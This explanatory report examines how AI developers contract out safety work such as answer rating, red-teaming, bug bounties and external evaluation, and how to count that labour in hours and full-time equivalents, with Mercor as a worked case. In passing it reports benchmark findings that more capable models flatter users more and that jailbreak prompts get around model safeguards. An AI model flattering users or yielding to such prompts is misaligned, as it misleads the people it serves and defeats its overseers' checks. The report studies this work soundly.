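# Outsourced AI safety work: how much AI developers contract out and how to count it

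## How AI developers buy in safety work

Outsourced AI safety work is done by people outside an AI developer's staff to make its systems safer or to test whether they are safe. Developers of large AI models, such as OpenAI, Google and Meta, buy ratings of model answers from labour suppliers, hire specialist firms to attack and test their models, reward outsiders who report faults, and fund research at universities and non-profits. No developer appears to publish a full count of the people involved, so any estimate has to draw on partial records. Making one requires knowing how a model comes to market, who does the outside work, and who employs them.

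### From raw model to release

A developer first trains a language model to predict text, using a very large body of writing. The resulting model can continue a passage fluently, but it does not reliably answer questions helpfully or decline dangerous ones. The developer trains it to do both in later rounds, which rely on human judgement. In supervised fine-tuning, people write example answers and the developer trains the model to imitate them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers the model has produced.

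La Nación's *Cómo es trabajar de entrenar y evaluar a una IA* quotes the general instructions that Outlier, a work platform owned by the data company Scale AI, gives its contributors: read the history of a conversation, assess two models' replies to the same request, decide which is better, and justify the choice. The developer then fits a second model, the reward model, to many such choices. The reward model gives each answer a score r, usually on the assumption that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of two points means about 88%. Further training pushes the language model towards high-scoring answers, so a rater's choice affects replies to questions the rater never saw.

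Some ratings serve only to measure a system, though to a rater the work can look the same as rating for training. Google told the Guardian that its raters' scores help it gauge how well its systems work but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reprints the 2025 investigation by Varsha Bansal that includes this statement. Bansal interviewed Antonio Casilli, a sociologist, for the investigation. Another interviewee rated pairs of answers against a set of guidelines, checking whether each was true and cited accurate sources. She sometimes had "sensitivity tasks", with prompts such as one asking about the benefits of conscripting child soldiers.

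Red-teaming means trying to make a model behave harmfully to find its weaknesses, and even one successful attack is a useful result. In an evaluation, the tester runs a set of tasks and records how often the model succeeds, for instance at helping with a cyberattack, or how often its safeguards hold. The developer may respond to the results by retraining the model, adding filters or delaying the launch. It usually reports its tests in a system card, which it publishes with the model.

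People continue to check models after release. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* relays 404 Media's reporting on Project Lily, in which contractors read real ChatGPT conversations and score the replies, including for sycophancy. Outsiders can therefore work at every stage after the initial training, from writing examples and comparing answers to attacking the model, testing it and checking it in use.

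### Four channels

Rating vendors supply labour in bulk. The developer pays the vendor, and the vendor or a subcontractor pays the rater by the hour or by the task. The instructions originate with the developer. *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues, 2026), citing earlier research, describes how the clients of outsourcing firms control what the work involves, how it is done and how long the partnership lasts. In December 2024, for example, Google sent contractors working on its Gemini chatbot a guideline that they could no longer skip prompts outside their expertise. The developer receives the finished ratings, and the rater usually keeps no rights in them.

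These vendors differ in how they organise people. *Where does AI come from?* (Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues, 2025) places them on a continuum from online marketplaces, where individuals pick up tasks with no lasting tie to anyone, to firms that employ, train and supervise teams. A firm has a payroll, while a marketplace has a list of registered users, some of whom may not have worked for months.

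Red-team and evaluation firms sell findings rather than labour. A developer may hire one on an ordinary commercial contract, but some external evaluators are government institutes or charities, and taxpayers or donors pay some or all of the cost of their work. The developer and evaluator agree on which model to test, what access to provide and which risks to examine, and the evaluator usually chooses the method. They also negotiate ownership. The developer receives the findings, the evaluator commonly keeps its own test materials, and the agreement sets out what each may publish.

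AI developers also buy red-teaming through rating platforms, so a search confined to red-team firms would miss some of it. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity, draws on a 2025 survey of 160 data workers in the United States. It includes a former Outlier worker's account of "adversarial probing", in which the worker had two hours to get a model to break and earned nothing if it did not.

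A developer can also pay individual testers. It may pay an expert, such as a virologist, to probe a model before release. Or it may run a bug bounty, which offers money for a specified kind of fault, such as a prompt that defeats the model's safeguards. The developer sets the rules and pays, often through a platform that handles the reports, and the testers decide how to attack. The developer can then use the report, and the tester usually has to keep the fault confidential at least until it is fixed. Because a bounty pays only for faults found, its records show the winners and their prizes but not the hours spent by testers who found nothing.

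Researchers have much more say over their work under grants and fellowships. The money may come from a developer, a foundation or a government. The funder sets a theme and chooses among proposals, but the researcher frames the question and normally publishes the results, with the rights staying with the researcher or a university. Fellowships are closer to employment because a fellow receives a stipend for some months and works under a mentor, who may work for a developer.

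### One chain, link by link

The best-documented contracting chain runs from Google to the people who rate Gemini. Google contracts with GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary. GlobalLogic employs some raters itself and gets others from at least seven staffing subcontractors, according to AWU-CWA and TechEquity. Their interviewees included workers from two of these subcontractors, Digitive and Cynet.

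Google, at the top of the contracting chain, sets the task and receives the ratings. The Nation (2025) describes GlobalLogic's workers as assigned to support Google engineers on projects that include Gemini. Google discloses little about these workers. After a round of layoffs, a spokesperson said that they "are employees of GlobalLogic or their subcontractors, not Alphabet", Google's parent company (quoted in PhoneArena's *Google's contractor layoffs reveal the messy human side of the AI boom*). Two years earlier, Google had declined to give numbers for its subcontracted workforce (Michigan Public, *Google's ghost workers are demanding to be seen by the tech giant*, 2023). It must at least know what it spends, because it pays the invoices.

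GlobalLogic's managers know the client, the guidelines and the pace of the work. In April 2025 the firm gave raters new rules on safety violations, which allowed a model to repeat a user's hate speech but not to produce its own. The subcontractors hold the employment records of the workers they supply. Some of these workers are temporary staff without paid holidays, and others are contractors without any paid leave. AWU-CWA and TechEquity suspect that GlobalLogic may use the arrangement to make the subcontractors bid against each other.

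Raters see the task and often the brand, but little else. Rachael Sawyer, a technical writer in Texas, expected to write when she answered a recruiter's message about a job as a "writing analyst". Instead she rated Gemini's output, and eventually she worked only on violent and sexual material. Another GlobalLogic worker told the Guardian, in the report that Casilli reprints, that she and her colleagues did not know where their ratings went or what they were for. Raters in that position cannot reliably tell a researcher which of their hours were safety work. Sawyer's case also shows how double counting can arise. The Guardian places her among workers contracted to Google through GlobalLogic, while The Nation calls her a GlobalLogic subcontractor. Adding GlobalLogic's workforce to its subcontractors' workforces could count someone like her twice.

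Much of this testimony comes from workers in dispute with the firms, and GlobalLogic declined to comment to either outlet. But there is little doubt that the layers of subcontracting exist, because Google mentions the subcontractors in its own statement.

Other chains are longer or more secretive. Tubaro and colleagues interviewed a French worker who checked whether a voice assistant had understood its users. The lead firm was American and reached the worker through a Chinese platform, which had used a Japanese website to post the job, a Spanish subcontractor to recruit and an Italian contractor to manage the daily work. The fieldwork dates from 2018 to 2022, before the chatbot boom, but OpenAI's current arrangements also have several layers. Mercor supplies reviewers for ChatGPT material, and a separate firm, Crossing Hurdles, has recruited for Project Lily. Often the worker never learns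 who the client is. Dias (2026), in *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable*, found job posts that gave only a nickname for the project.

Developers also share suppliers. Dias summarises *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* (2026), in which the Dutch research centre SOMO traced at least 30 data-work suppliers to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Amazon alone used 18. One supplier, Appen, worked for all of these companies except Google, which had ended its contract. A supplier's workforce therefore cannot simply be attributed to one developer.

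### Why developers go outside

The oldest reason for contracting out is the volume of work. More than 50,000 people labelled the 14 million images in ImageNet, the picture collection behind the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition. ImageNet's makers found them through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Tubaro and colleagues explain that such loose ties appeal to clients because they can take on many people when demand peaks and owe them nothing afterwards.

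Developers also need languages and expertise that their own staff lack. Outlier advertises up to $12.50 an hour for work in Swahili in Tanzania and up to $7.50 for Tagalog in the Philippines, according to Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026). The top advertised rate for doctors in the United States is $180. Cardiologists devise complex cases, review reports a model has written and rank its answers. Vendors do not always use the expertise they recruit. A worker with a PhD told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that one project recruited biology specialists but gave them the same tasks as people without advanced degrees.

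Cost matters, particularly in the choice of country. In *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues (2026) note that outsourcing firms often choose sites for their low wages and historical ties with the client's country. They cite a Time investigation into Sama, a San Francisco firm whose Kenyan employees earned less than two dollars an hour on work for ChatGPT. Cheap foreign labour cannot be the whole explanation, given what Outlier offers doctors and given that GlobalLogic's raters are mostly in the United States, with wages starting at $16 an hour. Tubaro and colleagues' account fits both cases better. In their account, technology companies keep the activities they regard as core and outsource the rest, along with responsibility for managing workers and setting their wages, but still impose their own standards.

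The Sama contract also transferred unpleasant work to outside staff, who classified disturbing content. Sawyer's job also shifted toward such content, and 70% of the workers in the AWU-CWA survey said their employer had asked them to sign a consent form for sensitive material. It is reasonable to infer that developers would rather their own staff not see this material, but these accounts don't establish why they outsource it.

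Independence is another reason to contract out safety work, mainly evaluation. A developer that tests its own model and then decides whether to sell it has an interest in the result, and an outsider with separate funding has less of one. Google describes its raters' work as "external feedback", but an external supplier may still depend on its client for income. Dias reports that SOMO found one data-work firm that got 48% of its profits from a single technology company. An evaluator that relies on a developer's fees raises the same doubt about independence.

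### What an employee count leaves out

A company's employee count covers only the people on its own payroll. Contract staff became the majority of Alphabet's global workforce in 2018, according to Fortune's *Alphabet AI workers illegally silenced pay complaint alleges* (2025), so the official headcount that year covered less than half of the people who worked for the company. Adding the vendors' employee counts would still leave out independent contractors, who made up about a fifth of the workers in the AWU-CWA survey.

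These workers' employment status is disputed. Scale AI, its subsidiary Smart Ecosystem and the staffing firm HireArt agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims over unpaid wages and expenses in California. Infobae reports that the companies maintained the workers were independent contractors. *Invisible Workers Visible Harms* (2026), from Germany's development agency GIZ, describes many data workers further down the contracting chain, in Asia and Africa, who have no written terms of employment. Confidentiality terms stop many others from saying whom they work for.

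### Heads, hours, full-time equivalents and spending

A headcount gives the same weight to someone who worked one evening as to someone who worked all year. Among the European Outlier contributors in the study that La Nación covers, some earned more than €4,000 a month and others barely €100, but each counts as one person. The count also depends on the period it covers. Workers in the AWU-CWA survey had been with their current employer for a median of one year, so the number who work for a vendor over a year can far exceed the number working on any given day.

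Hours measure the labour directly. The median worker in the same survey was paid for 29 hours a week, or 1,508 hours over 52 weeks. Two-thirds of respondents also spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for this time. Adding three hours a week would bring the annual total to 1,664.

A full-time equivalent (FTE) is one person's full working year, here 2,000 hours:

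FTE = number of people × average hours per person per year ÷ 2,000

By this formula, the median worker counts as about 0.75 FTE on paid hours alone and 0.83 with waiting time included, so four such workers equal roughly three full-time staff. The survey's respondents came through social media and worker networks, so these figures are an illustration rather than a fair average for the trade.

Headcount and total hours can move in opposite directions. In Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, a contractor on a leading AI laboratory's project says the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task while the project's workforce tripled. If the number of tasks stayed the same and the time for each fell by half, total hours would halve even though headcount tripled.

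A developer's accounts record spending, which is the hardest of the four measures to convert into a number of workers. The developer pays more than the workers receive, because each intermediary has costs and takes a margin. Pay also varies widely. At Outlier's top advertised rates, $1,800 buys ten hours of work from an American doctor or 240 hours from a Tagalog speaker in the Philippines.

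## Deciding what counts as outsourced safety work

The same records can produce very different totals for outsourced safety work, depending on the definition used. Counting everyone who marks a chatbot's answers as harmful gives a far larger figure than counting only the experts who test whether a model would help someone make a bioweapon. Before starting, an estimator has to decide which tasks qualify, what relationship to the developer makes work outsourced, and what unit to count in.

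### Which tasks are safety work

Researchers disagree about what counts as AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend the "Safety Conception", under which a research project belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. That includes work on bias, misinformation and invasions of privacy, as well as on terrorism and AI systems that act against human interests. They argue that many people in the field would probably accept this definition if asked, but in practice often reserve the name for work on catastrophic risks from future systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini prefer the wider definition because it means judging each attempt to reduce harm on its merits.

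A count restricted to severe risks is useful for estimating how much outside labour goes into preventing mass-casualty attacks, which would be hard to tell from a total made up mostly of people checking for insults. But it excludes much of what most readers would call safety work, including the work of Sama's employees in Kenya, who classified disturbing content for ChatGPT.

An intermediate choice is to count all testing for harm and all work on safeguards, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) used a similarly wide definition to review 210 safety benchmarks, the standard test sets researchers use to compare models. They wrote down their definition and coded every benchmark against a fixed scheme, and anyone counting workers needs to do the same. Of the 210 benchmarks, 170 tested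 for already well-understood risks, such as biased answers or harmful replies to a fixed list of prompts. If paid testing follows the same pattern, widening the definition from severe risks to all harms will mostly add routine checks for familiar problems.

Another proposed boundary separates safety from security. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) ties safety to non-adversarial settings, where nobody is attacking the system. Someone who tricks a chatbot into giving dangerous instructions would then be doing security work, and a strict reading would exclude all red-teaming from the count. It makes more sense to decide by the harm at stake. Finding a prompt that gets a model to explain how to build a bomb belongs in the count, but finding a software flaw that exposes customers' billing records does not.

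### The dispute over preference training

Whether to count ordinary rating as safety work could change the total more than any other choice, because vendors supply it in bulk. *A Brief Explainer on the Simplest Form of AI Alignment* (2025) notes that developers use preference training, or RLHF, both to keep a chatbot's answers safe and to match people's preferences in tasks such as planning and summarising.

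People who count reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as safety work can point to its purpose. Researchers first presented it as a way of aligning models with human intentions, according to the Effective Altruism Forum post *Alignment and capabilities*, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini list research on it among efforts to reduce harm. The main objection, which also appears in the forum post, is that AI companies want aligned systems because they are more useful, so they would have reason to pay for RLHF even if they cared nothing about safety.

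The commercial value of RLHF is disputed. Paul Christiano, who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI, debated it with a critic in the comments on his post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. The critic guessed that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and credited RLHF with most of its success. Christiano replied that training on good example dialogues would have worked nearly as well, and that easy public access to a conversational assistant mattered more. They came closer to agreeing on the size of ChatGPT's effect after the critic explained that $10 billion was only 2–5% of annual AI investment, which the critic defined in a way that put the total at $200–500 billion. They did not settle how much of the effect to credit to RLHF. The critic later cited the erratic behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot as evidence that the alternatives to RLHF were inferior,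 but that argument relied on a guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

Commercial value is a poor test of what counts as safety work, because a rule that excluded anything profitable would also exclude much red-teaming. The critic thought controversial remarks had been the biggest problem with earlier chatbots, which would make preventing such remarks valuable to a company. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, similarly observe that the first company to "tame" its models could capture the market.

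Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, looked for an answer in test scores. They use the title word for presenting gains in general ability as progress on safety. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics and medical questions, in a table B with one row per model, and rescaled each column to have the same mean and spread. They then used principal component analysis to find PC₁, the weighted combination of the tests along which the models differed most. Each model's place on it gave a capabilities score:

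capabilities score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

The capabilities score alone accounted for about 71% of the variation in the table. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by this score and by their results on each safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the same order, 0% means no consistent relation, and −100% means the reverse order. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the general-ability tests correlated with each other at 67.5% on average.

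Scores on tests of human preference tended to rise with general capability. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, in which language models grade conversations by standards meant to match human preferences, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, where users vote between answers from two anonymous models. Results often differed for tests of specific harmful behaviour. Resistance to three kinds of jailbreak, meaning prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, had correlations from −28% to −43% with capability. The correlation for avoiding sycophancy was −67%, so more capable models tended to flatter users more. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to general capability.

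These results suggest that asking raters which of two answers they prefer mainly rewards ability, while asking them about a particular harm can address problems that greater ability does not solve. This inference is indirect because Ren and colleagues compared finished models and did not measure how much an hour of rating contributed to any of them. A benchmark can also track general ability and still measure something that matters for safety.

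The disagreement is about whether to classify work by its effects or its aims. Ren and colleagues want safety research to improve safety more than general progress would. Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask whether the work aims to reduce harm, so telling raters to mark down abusive answers could qualify even if a larger model would have stopped giving such answers anyway. The effects of one rater's work are practically impossible to observe. Aims are easier to find because they appear in instructions and contracts, but people sometimes have reasons to misstate them. Ren and colleagues warn that companies may present ability gains as safety gains to look good, and that researchers may do the same to win grants.

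Later studies give more reason not to draw the line from benchmark correlations. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. Benchmarks meant to measure the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) asks whether a tendency to refuse harmful requests is a single measurable property at all. But Desai and colleagues also found support for Ren and colleagues' concern. Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, tracked reasoning benchmarks more closely than it did other bias benchmarks.

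Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found that a safety benchmark's correlation with general knowledge can depend on the scoring formula. They studied R-Judge, which asks a model whether records of AI agents' actions are unsafe. Across 20 models, scores that weighted safe and unsafe records equally had a correlation of 0.71 with a general knowledge test. Scores on the safe records alone had a correlation of 0.16, although that correlation had been 0.85 for the first nine models.

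A workable compromise is to count raters' time as safety work when they are asked whether an answer is dangerous, hateful or abusive, but not when they are asked whether it is accurate or well written. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates annotators, who label data or rank outputs, from safety and moderation workers, who look for potential harms before release. One person can do both jobs, like the Gemini rater who compared ordinary answers but sometimes received "sensitivity tasks". The compromise will miss some safety work, because a rater asked only which answer is better may reject one partly for being offensive.

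### Which ties to a developer count

Government statisticians have long faced a similar problem in counting research staff. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, an international guide to measuring research and development, separates an organisation's own employees from "external R&D personnel", who are fully integrated into its projects but not on its payroll. Neither group includes people at another organisation that carries out research to order. By that standard, a developer could count a contractor working inside its research team, but not the staff of an evaluation firm that chose its own methods and delivered a report. Buying such a report is clearly outsourcing, so a count of outsourced safety work has to be broader than the manual's category. The manual's advice to report internal and external staff separately is still useful, because it lets readers subtract a group they would have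 excluded.

The manual gives little weight to the source of a grant. Under its rules, a university should count a grant holder who is not on its payroll as external staff if the person receives compensation for the research from any source. The researcher is therefore counted where the research happens, which may be a university or a non-profit with no formal link to a developer. A grant from a developer clearly ties the work to that developer. Work funded by a foundation may help developers even if none of them commissioned it, so only a broad definition should include it.

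Some testers receive no money. Gillespie and colleagues report that AI companies have compensated outside experts with prestige, job opportunities or API credits, which let them use a model through its programming interface for free. OpenAI asked more than 50 experts to help test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. Counting only people paid fees or wages would leave out experts who accepted credits for the same work.

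Volunteers can inflate a headcount. At the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023, more than 2,000 people, including novices and children, tried to make leading models produce harmful content. If each had spent one hour, 2,000 people would have contributed a total of one FTE. The OECD counts volunteers only if their skills are comparable to those of employees, their work follows a plan, and the project depends on their contribution. Most of the conference volunteers would probably not meet these conditions, and a broad count that includes them should at least show them separately.

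In government testing, the developer doesn't pay for the work, but it gives the testers access to its model and may receive findings that its own staff would otherwise have had to produce. An access agreement is therefore a reasonable basis for counting the work as outsourced. The testers' independence affects how far to trust their findings, not whether to count the work.

### Three definitions and six cases

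The choices about tasks and ties combine into three definitions, each of which contains the one before it:

- **Narrow:** research or testing aimed at severe risks, for which the developer pays. Severe risks here means mass-casualty weapons, large-scale cyberattacks and loss of human control over AI.
- **Middle:** all safety research, testing for harm and work on safeguards that the developer either pays for or supports through an agreement on access, credits or other help.
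- **Broad:** everything in the middle definition, plus the harm-related part of ordinary rating, safety work funded by outside grants or public bodies without such an agreement, and volunteering at organised tests.

Raters who score chatbot answers for harm usually do so as part of a mixed assignment. Only the broad definition includes that work, and it includes only the time spent on harm. If the whole assignment is a safety test, the middle definition includes it too, so Outlier's "adversarial probing" would qualify. When a developer pays a biosecurity expert to test whether its model would help someone make a pathogen, all three definitions include the work.

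Bug-bounty hunters are harder to classify. Gillespie and colleagues note that the relationship between AI red-teaming and bug bounties is still unsettled. A bounty for finding harmful model behaviour fits the middle definition, and a bounty for bypassing safeguards against biological weapons also fits the narrow one. The middle definition also includes the unpaid hours of hunters who find nothing, because they worked under the developer's published terms.

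A government institute that tests a model for severe risks under an access agreement falls outside the narrow definition only because the developer does not pay. A fellow with philanthropic funding and a mentor from the developer's staff has a weaker tie to the developer, and counts only under the broad definition unless the developer also provides money or agrees to provide special access. The mentor's time is already part of the developer's in-house labour, and the mentor's advice is not an agreement between the developer and the fellow.

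When one developer tests another's model, the testers count as outside help for the company that made the model. But in an industry total, they are already counted as a developer's employees, so adding them to the outsourced workforce would count them twice in any comparison with in-house staff.

| Case | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater scoring a chatbot answer for harm during ordinary rating | No | No | Yes, for the time spent on harm |
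| Biosecurity tester paid by the developer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bug-bounty hunter looking for harmful model behaviour | Only for a paid report on a severe risk | Yes | Yes |
| Government institute testing for severe risks under an access agreement | No | Yes | Yes |
| Philanthropy-funded fellow mentored by a developer's employee | No | No | Yes |
| One developer testing another's model by agreement, without payment | No | Yes for the tested developer; no in an industry total | Yes for the tested developer; no in an industry total |

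### Choosing the unit

The best unit depends on the question. Headcount suits questions about how many people see disturbing material or might need legal protection. Full-time equivalents (FTE) are better for comparing outside labour with a developer's own staff. Hours are the most useful unit to record, because anyone can convert them to FTE later. Spending suits questions about budgets, but it misses unpaid work and can be hard to find in company accounts. For example, the OECD's rules place the cost of external research staff under "other current costs" rather than labour costs, so it would not appear in the wage bill.

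An invented example shows how far counts in different units can diverge. Suppose a vendor supplies 1,000 raters who each work 10 hours a week for 50 weeks and spend 15% of their time on safety work. The 15% is assumed for the arithmetic, and a real estimate would need evidence for it.

1,000 raters × 10 hours × 50 weeks = 500,000 hours

500,000 hours ÷ 2,000 = 250 FTE

250 FTE × 0.15 = 37.5 safety FTE

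The same workforce can therefore be counted as 1,000 people, 250 FTE or 37.5 safety FTE. The last figure assumes that safety work makes up 15% of the total. A share of 5% would give 12.5 safety FTE, and 30% would give 75.

How the vendor divides the work also matters. All 1,000 raters might spend an hour and a half a week on questions about harm, or 150 raters might do nothing else and the other 850 none of it. Both arrangements amount to 37.5 safety FTE, but the number of people doing safety work is 1,000 in the first and 150 in the second. The middle definition counts none of the work in the first arrangement and all 37.5 FTE in the second. An estimate based on it could therefore rise because a vendor reorganised its teams, without any increase in safety work. Reporting the broad figure as well would reveal this, because that figure would stay the same.

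### A coding rule

Two people should first apply the following rule separately to the same small sample of records, compare their answers, and clarify the wording wherever they disagree.

1. **Record.** Make one entry for each person, assignment, developer and calendar year. Exclude the developer's own employees. For an industry total, exclude employees of every developer.
2. **Task.** Read the instructions, contract or grant description, and ignore the name of the team or programme. If the whole assignment concerns severe risks as defined above, write *severe*. If the whole assignment is research, testing or safeguards against harm more generally, write *harm*. If only part of it asks about harm or uses prompts chosen to provoke harm, write *mixed*. Otherwise exclude it.
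3. **Tie.** If the developer's money reaches the person as wages, fees, a prize or a grant, including through a vendor, write *paid*. If not, but the person or their employer works under the developer's published bounty terms or an agreement for access, credits or other help, write *agreed*. If neither applies but an outside grant, a fellowship or a public testing body funds the work, or the person volunteers at an organised test, write *other*. Otherwise exclude it.
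4. **Definition.** *Severe* with *paid* is narrow. *Severe* or *harm*, with *paid* or *agreed*, is middle. Every entry that remains is broad. Narrow entries also count as middle, and middle entries as broad.
5. **Amount.** Enter the hours worked, and for *mixed* assignments only the hours spent on harm. If the hours are missing, write *unknown* and never zero. Divide total hours by 2,000 to get FTE.
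6. **Duplicates.** Count each person once per year in a headcount, however many assignments they have. If a vendor and its subcontractor both list a worker, keep the entry from the firm that pays the worker.
7. **Doubt.** If the documents support two codes, use the one that meets fewer definitions and mark the entry for review.

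## Estimating the safety work done by contracted raters

A count of outsourced safety work depends on the hours contract raters work, which rating vendors don't usually publish. The vendors' revenue becomes public more often, through company accounts, announcements to investors or leaked documents. An estimator who also knows the share of that revenue paid to workers and their hourly pay can calculate the hours.

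### From revenue to full-time equivalents

The calculation is:

safety FTE = R × d × w ÷ p ÷ H × s

Here R is the vendor's revenue, d the fraction of it that comes from AI developers, w the fraction that goes to workers, p their average hourly pay, H the working hours in the period (2,000 for a full year, 1,000 for half a year) and s the safety share, meaning the fraction of paid hours spent on safety work. Multiplying R by d and w gives the amount workers are paid from AI developers' money, and dividing that by p gives the number of paid hours. For half a year, the result is the average number of FTE over those six months.

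Errors compound because every step is a multiplication or division. If the pay figure is double the true one, the estimate will be half what it should be. If the safety share is also half the true one, the estimate will be a quarter of what it should be.

R should be gross revenue, the total customers paid before the vendor paid its workers. Some firms report only what they keep after paying workers, and applying w to that figure would greatly underestimate the workforce. Run rates, which usually multiply the latest month's revenue by twelve, lead to an overestimate when a company is growing. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, puts the vendor Mercor's run rate at $2 billion in June 2026 but its actual revenue for the first half of that year at $614 million. Using half the run rate, $1 billion, would overstate that revenue by 63%.

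The developer fraction d excludes work done for banks and other ordinary businesses. When a vendor hired by a developer subcontracts work to another vendor, the same money appears in both vendors' revenue, so the calculation should include only the vendor that the developer pays directly.

Vendors seldom publish w, but their gross margin sets a ceiling on it. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the work. A vendor that treats workers' pay as a direct cost and has a 30% margin cannot have paid them more than 70% of its revenue.

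Average hourly pay should be total pay divided by total hours, which can differ greatly from the average of the rates in workers' contracts. Suppose a lawyer works 5 hours at $150 an hour and a writer works 35 hours at $30. The average of their rates is $90, but together they earn $1,800 for 40 hours, or $45 an hour. An estimator who divided $1,800 by $90 would count only 20 hours, half the actual number.

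### Mercor in the first half of 2026

Mercor hires professionals on contract to train and test AI models. Its $614 million revenue figure comes from financial documents described in The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91% of that revenue came from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Mercor has told potential investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

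The fraction paid to workers, about two-thirds, is less certain. It comes from *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's report. The summary contains at least one mistake. It describes a 70% rise in revenue as growth over the same period a year earlier, but The Information compared the half-year with all of 2025. Still, two-thirds is consistent with the 33% gross margin the summary gives for the second quarter.

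For hourly pay, Mercor advertises an "average contracted rate" of $90 on its website, without explaining how it worked out the average. The calculation before any safety share is then:

$614 million × 0.91 = $558.7 million from model developers

$558.7 million × 2/3 = $372.5 million paid to workers

$372.5 million ÷ $90 = 4.14 million hours

4.14 million hours ÷ 1,000 = 4,140 FTE

Through Mercor, developers were therefore buying the labour of about 4,100 full-time people, on safety and everything else combined.

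Hourly pay is the most doubtful figure in this part of the calculation. Felicis' *the horizon of expertise*, an investor's post from Mercor's previous funding round, gives an average of $85, which would raise the result only to 4,380 FTE. The larger risk is that Mercor averaged the rates in its contracts without weighting them by hours, in which case a few highly paid specialists could pull the figure up. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters advertised $400 an hour for attorneys, while a video editor in Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* answered a Mercor advert offering up to $45.

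Pay has also fallen on some projects. Wilkins reports in Futurism that AI companies such as Mercor have scrapped thousands of contracts and restarted the work at much lower rates. If the true average were $45, the same money would have paid for 8,280 FTE. The $45 figure is deliberately low for a company that recruits doctors and lawyers, but nothing Mercor has published rules it out.

The other terms affect the total less. Mercor's gross margin was about 27% in 2025, so workers may have received as much as 73% of revenue early in 2026. Using 73% for the whole half-year would add about a tenth to the total. The formula also omits the vendor's own staff, some of whom manage the projects. Mercor had more than 400 employees in July 2026, so including all of them would add roughly another tenth.

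### Why Mercor's headcount is so much higher

Mercor's reported daily payouts offer a check on the result. Two-thirds of its total revenue for the half-year, including revenue from other customers, is $409 million, or about $2.3 million a day over 181 days. This is close to the $2 million that Sacra gives as an earlier figure. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, reports that Mercor was paying more than $4 million a day by August. That is close to two-thirds of June's $2 billion run rate, which comes to $3.7 million a day. These checks support the revenue and worker fractions but cannot test the hourly rate, and all the figures ultimately come from Mercor.

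The headcount looks much harder to reconcile. The New York Times article has Mercor paying 30,000 contractors, roughly seven for every full-time equivalent. Dividing the payouts by the hourly rate, and then by 30,000 people, gives the average paid hours per person:

| Period | Paid out per day | Hourly rate used | Paid hours per person per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $1.5 million | $85 | 4.1 |
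| First half of 2026, average | $2.3 million | $90 | 5.9 |
| August 2026 | $4 million | $90 | 10.4 |

An average this low is plausible because the work stops and starts. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (科技迷M, 2026), a Chinese translation of a feature by the journalist Josh Dzieza, follows a worker called Katya whose first Mercor project was paused after two days and then cancelled. On her next project, managers announced new tasks half an hour ahead, and hundreds of people rushed to claim them before they ran out. A television writer waited months between bursts of work, and a screenwriter heard for five weeks that her project was about to resume. All three could be counted as Mercor contractors for the year, though each was paid for only part of it.

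Some of the gap comes from unpaid time. When the television writer ran over the time limit for a task, he switched off the timing software to look faster and finished without pay. A count of work done should include such hours, but even with them, 30,000 people would not amount to 30,000 full-time jobs. If everyone had worked an unpaid hour for each paid one in the first half of 2026, they would still have averaged about 12 hours a week.

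The number 30,000 is suspect because sources use it for three different quantities. Felicis used it in 2025 for the size of Mercor's network, Mint used it for the number of people Mercor hired that year, and Dzieza, citing the company, used it for the number who work in a given week. It is unlikely that all three stayed at 30,000 while daily payouts more than doubled. If more than 30,000 people now work in a given week, the average hours in the last row of the table are too high.

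Counts of registered users are an even worse measure of the workforce. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026), by Mercor's chief executive, describes more than five million experts in Mercor's network "getting paid to train frontier AI models". Dividing $4 million a day among five million people would give each person 80 cents, so most of the network cannot be doing regular paid work. The total is so large partly because Mercor keeps one listing per profession open whether or not a project is running, and draws on the applicants when work arrives.

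### Google's raters at GlobalLogic

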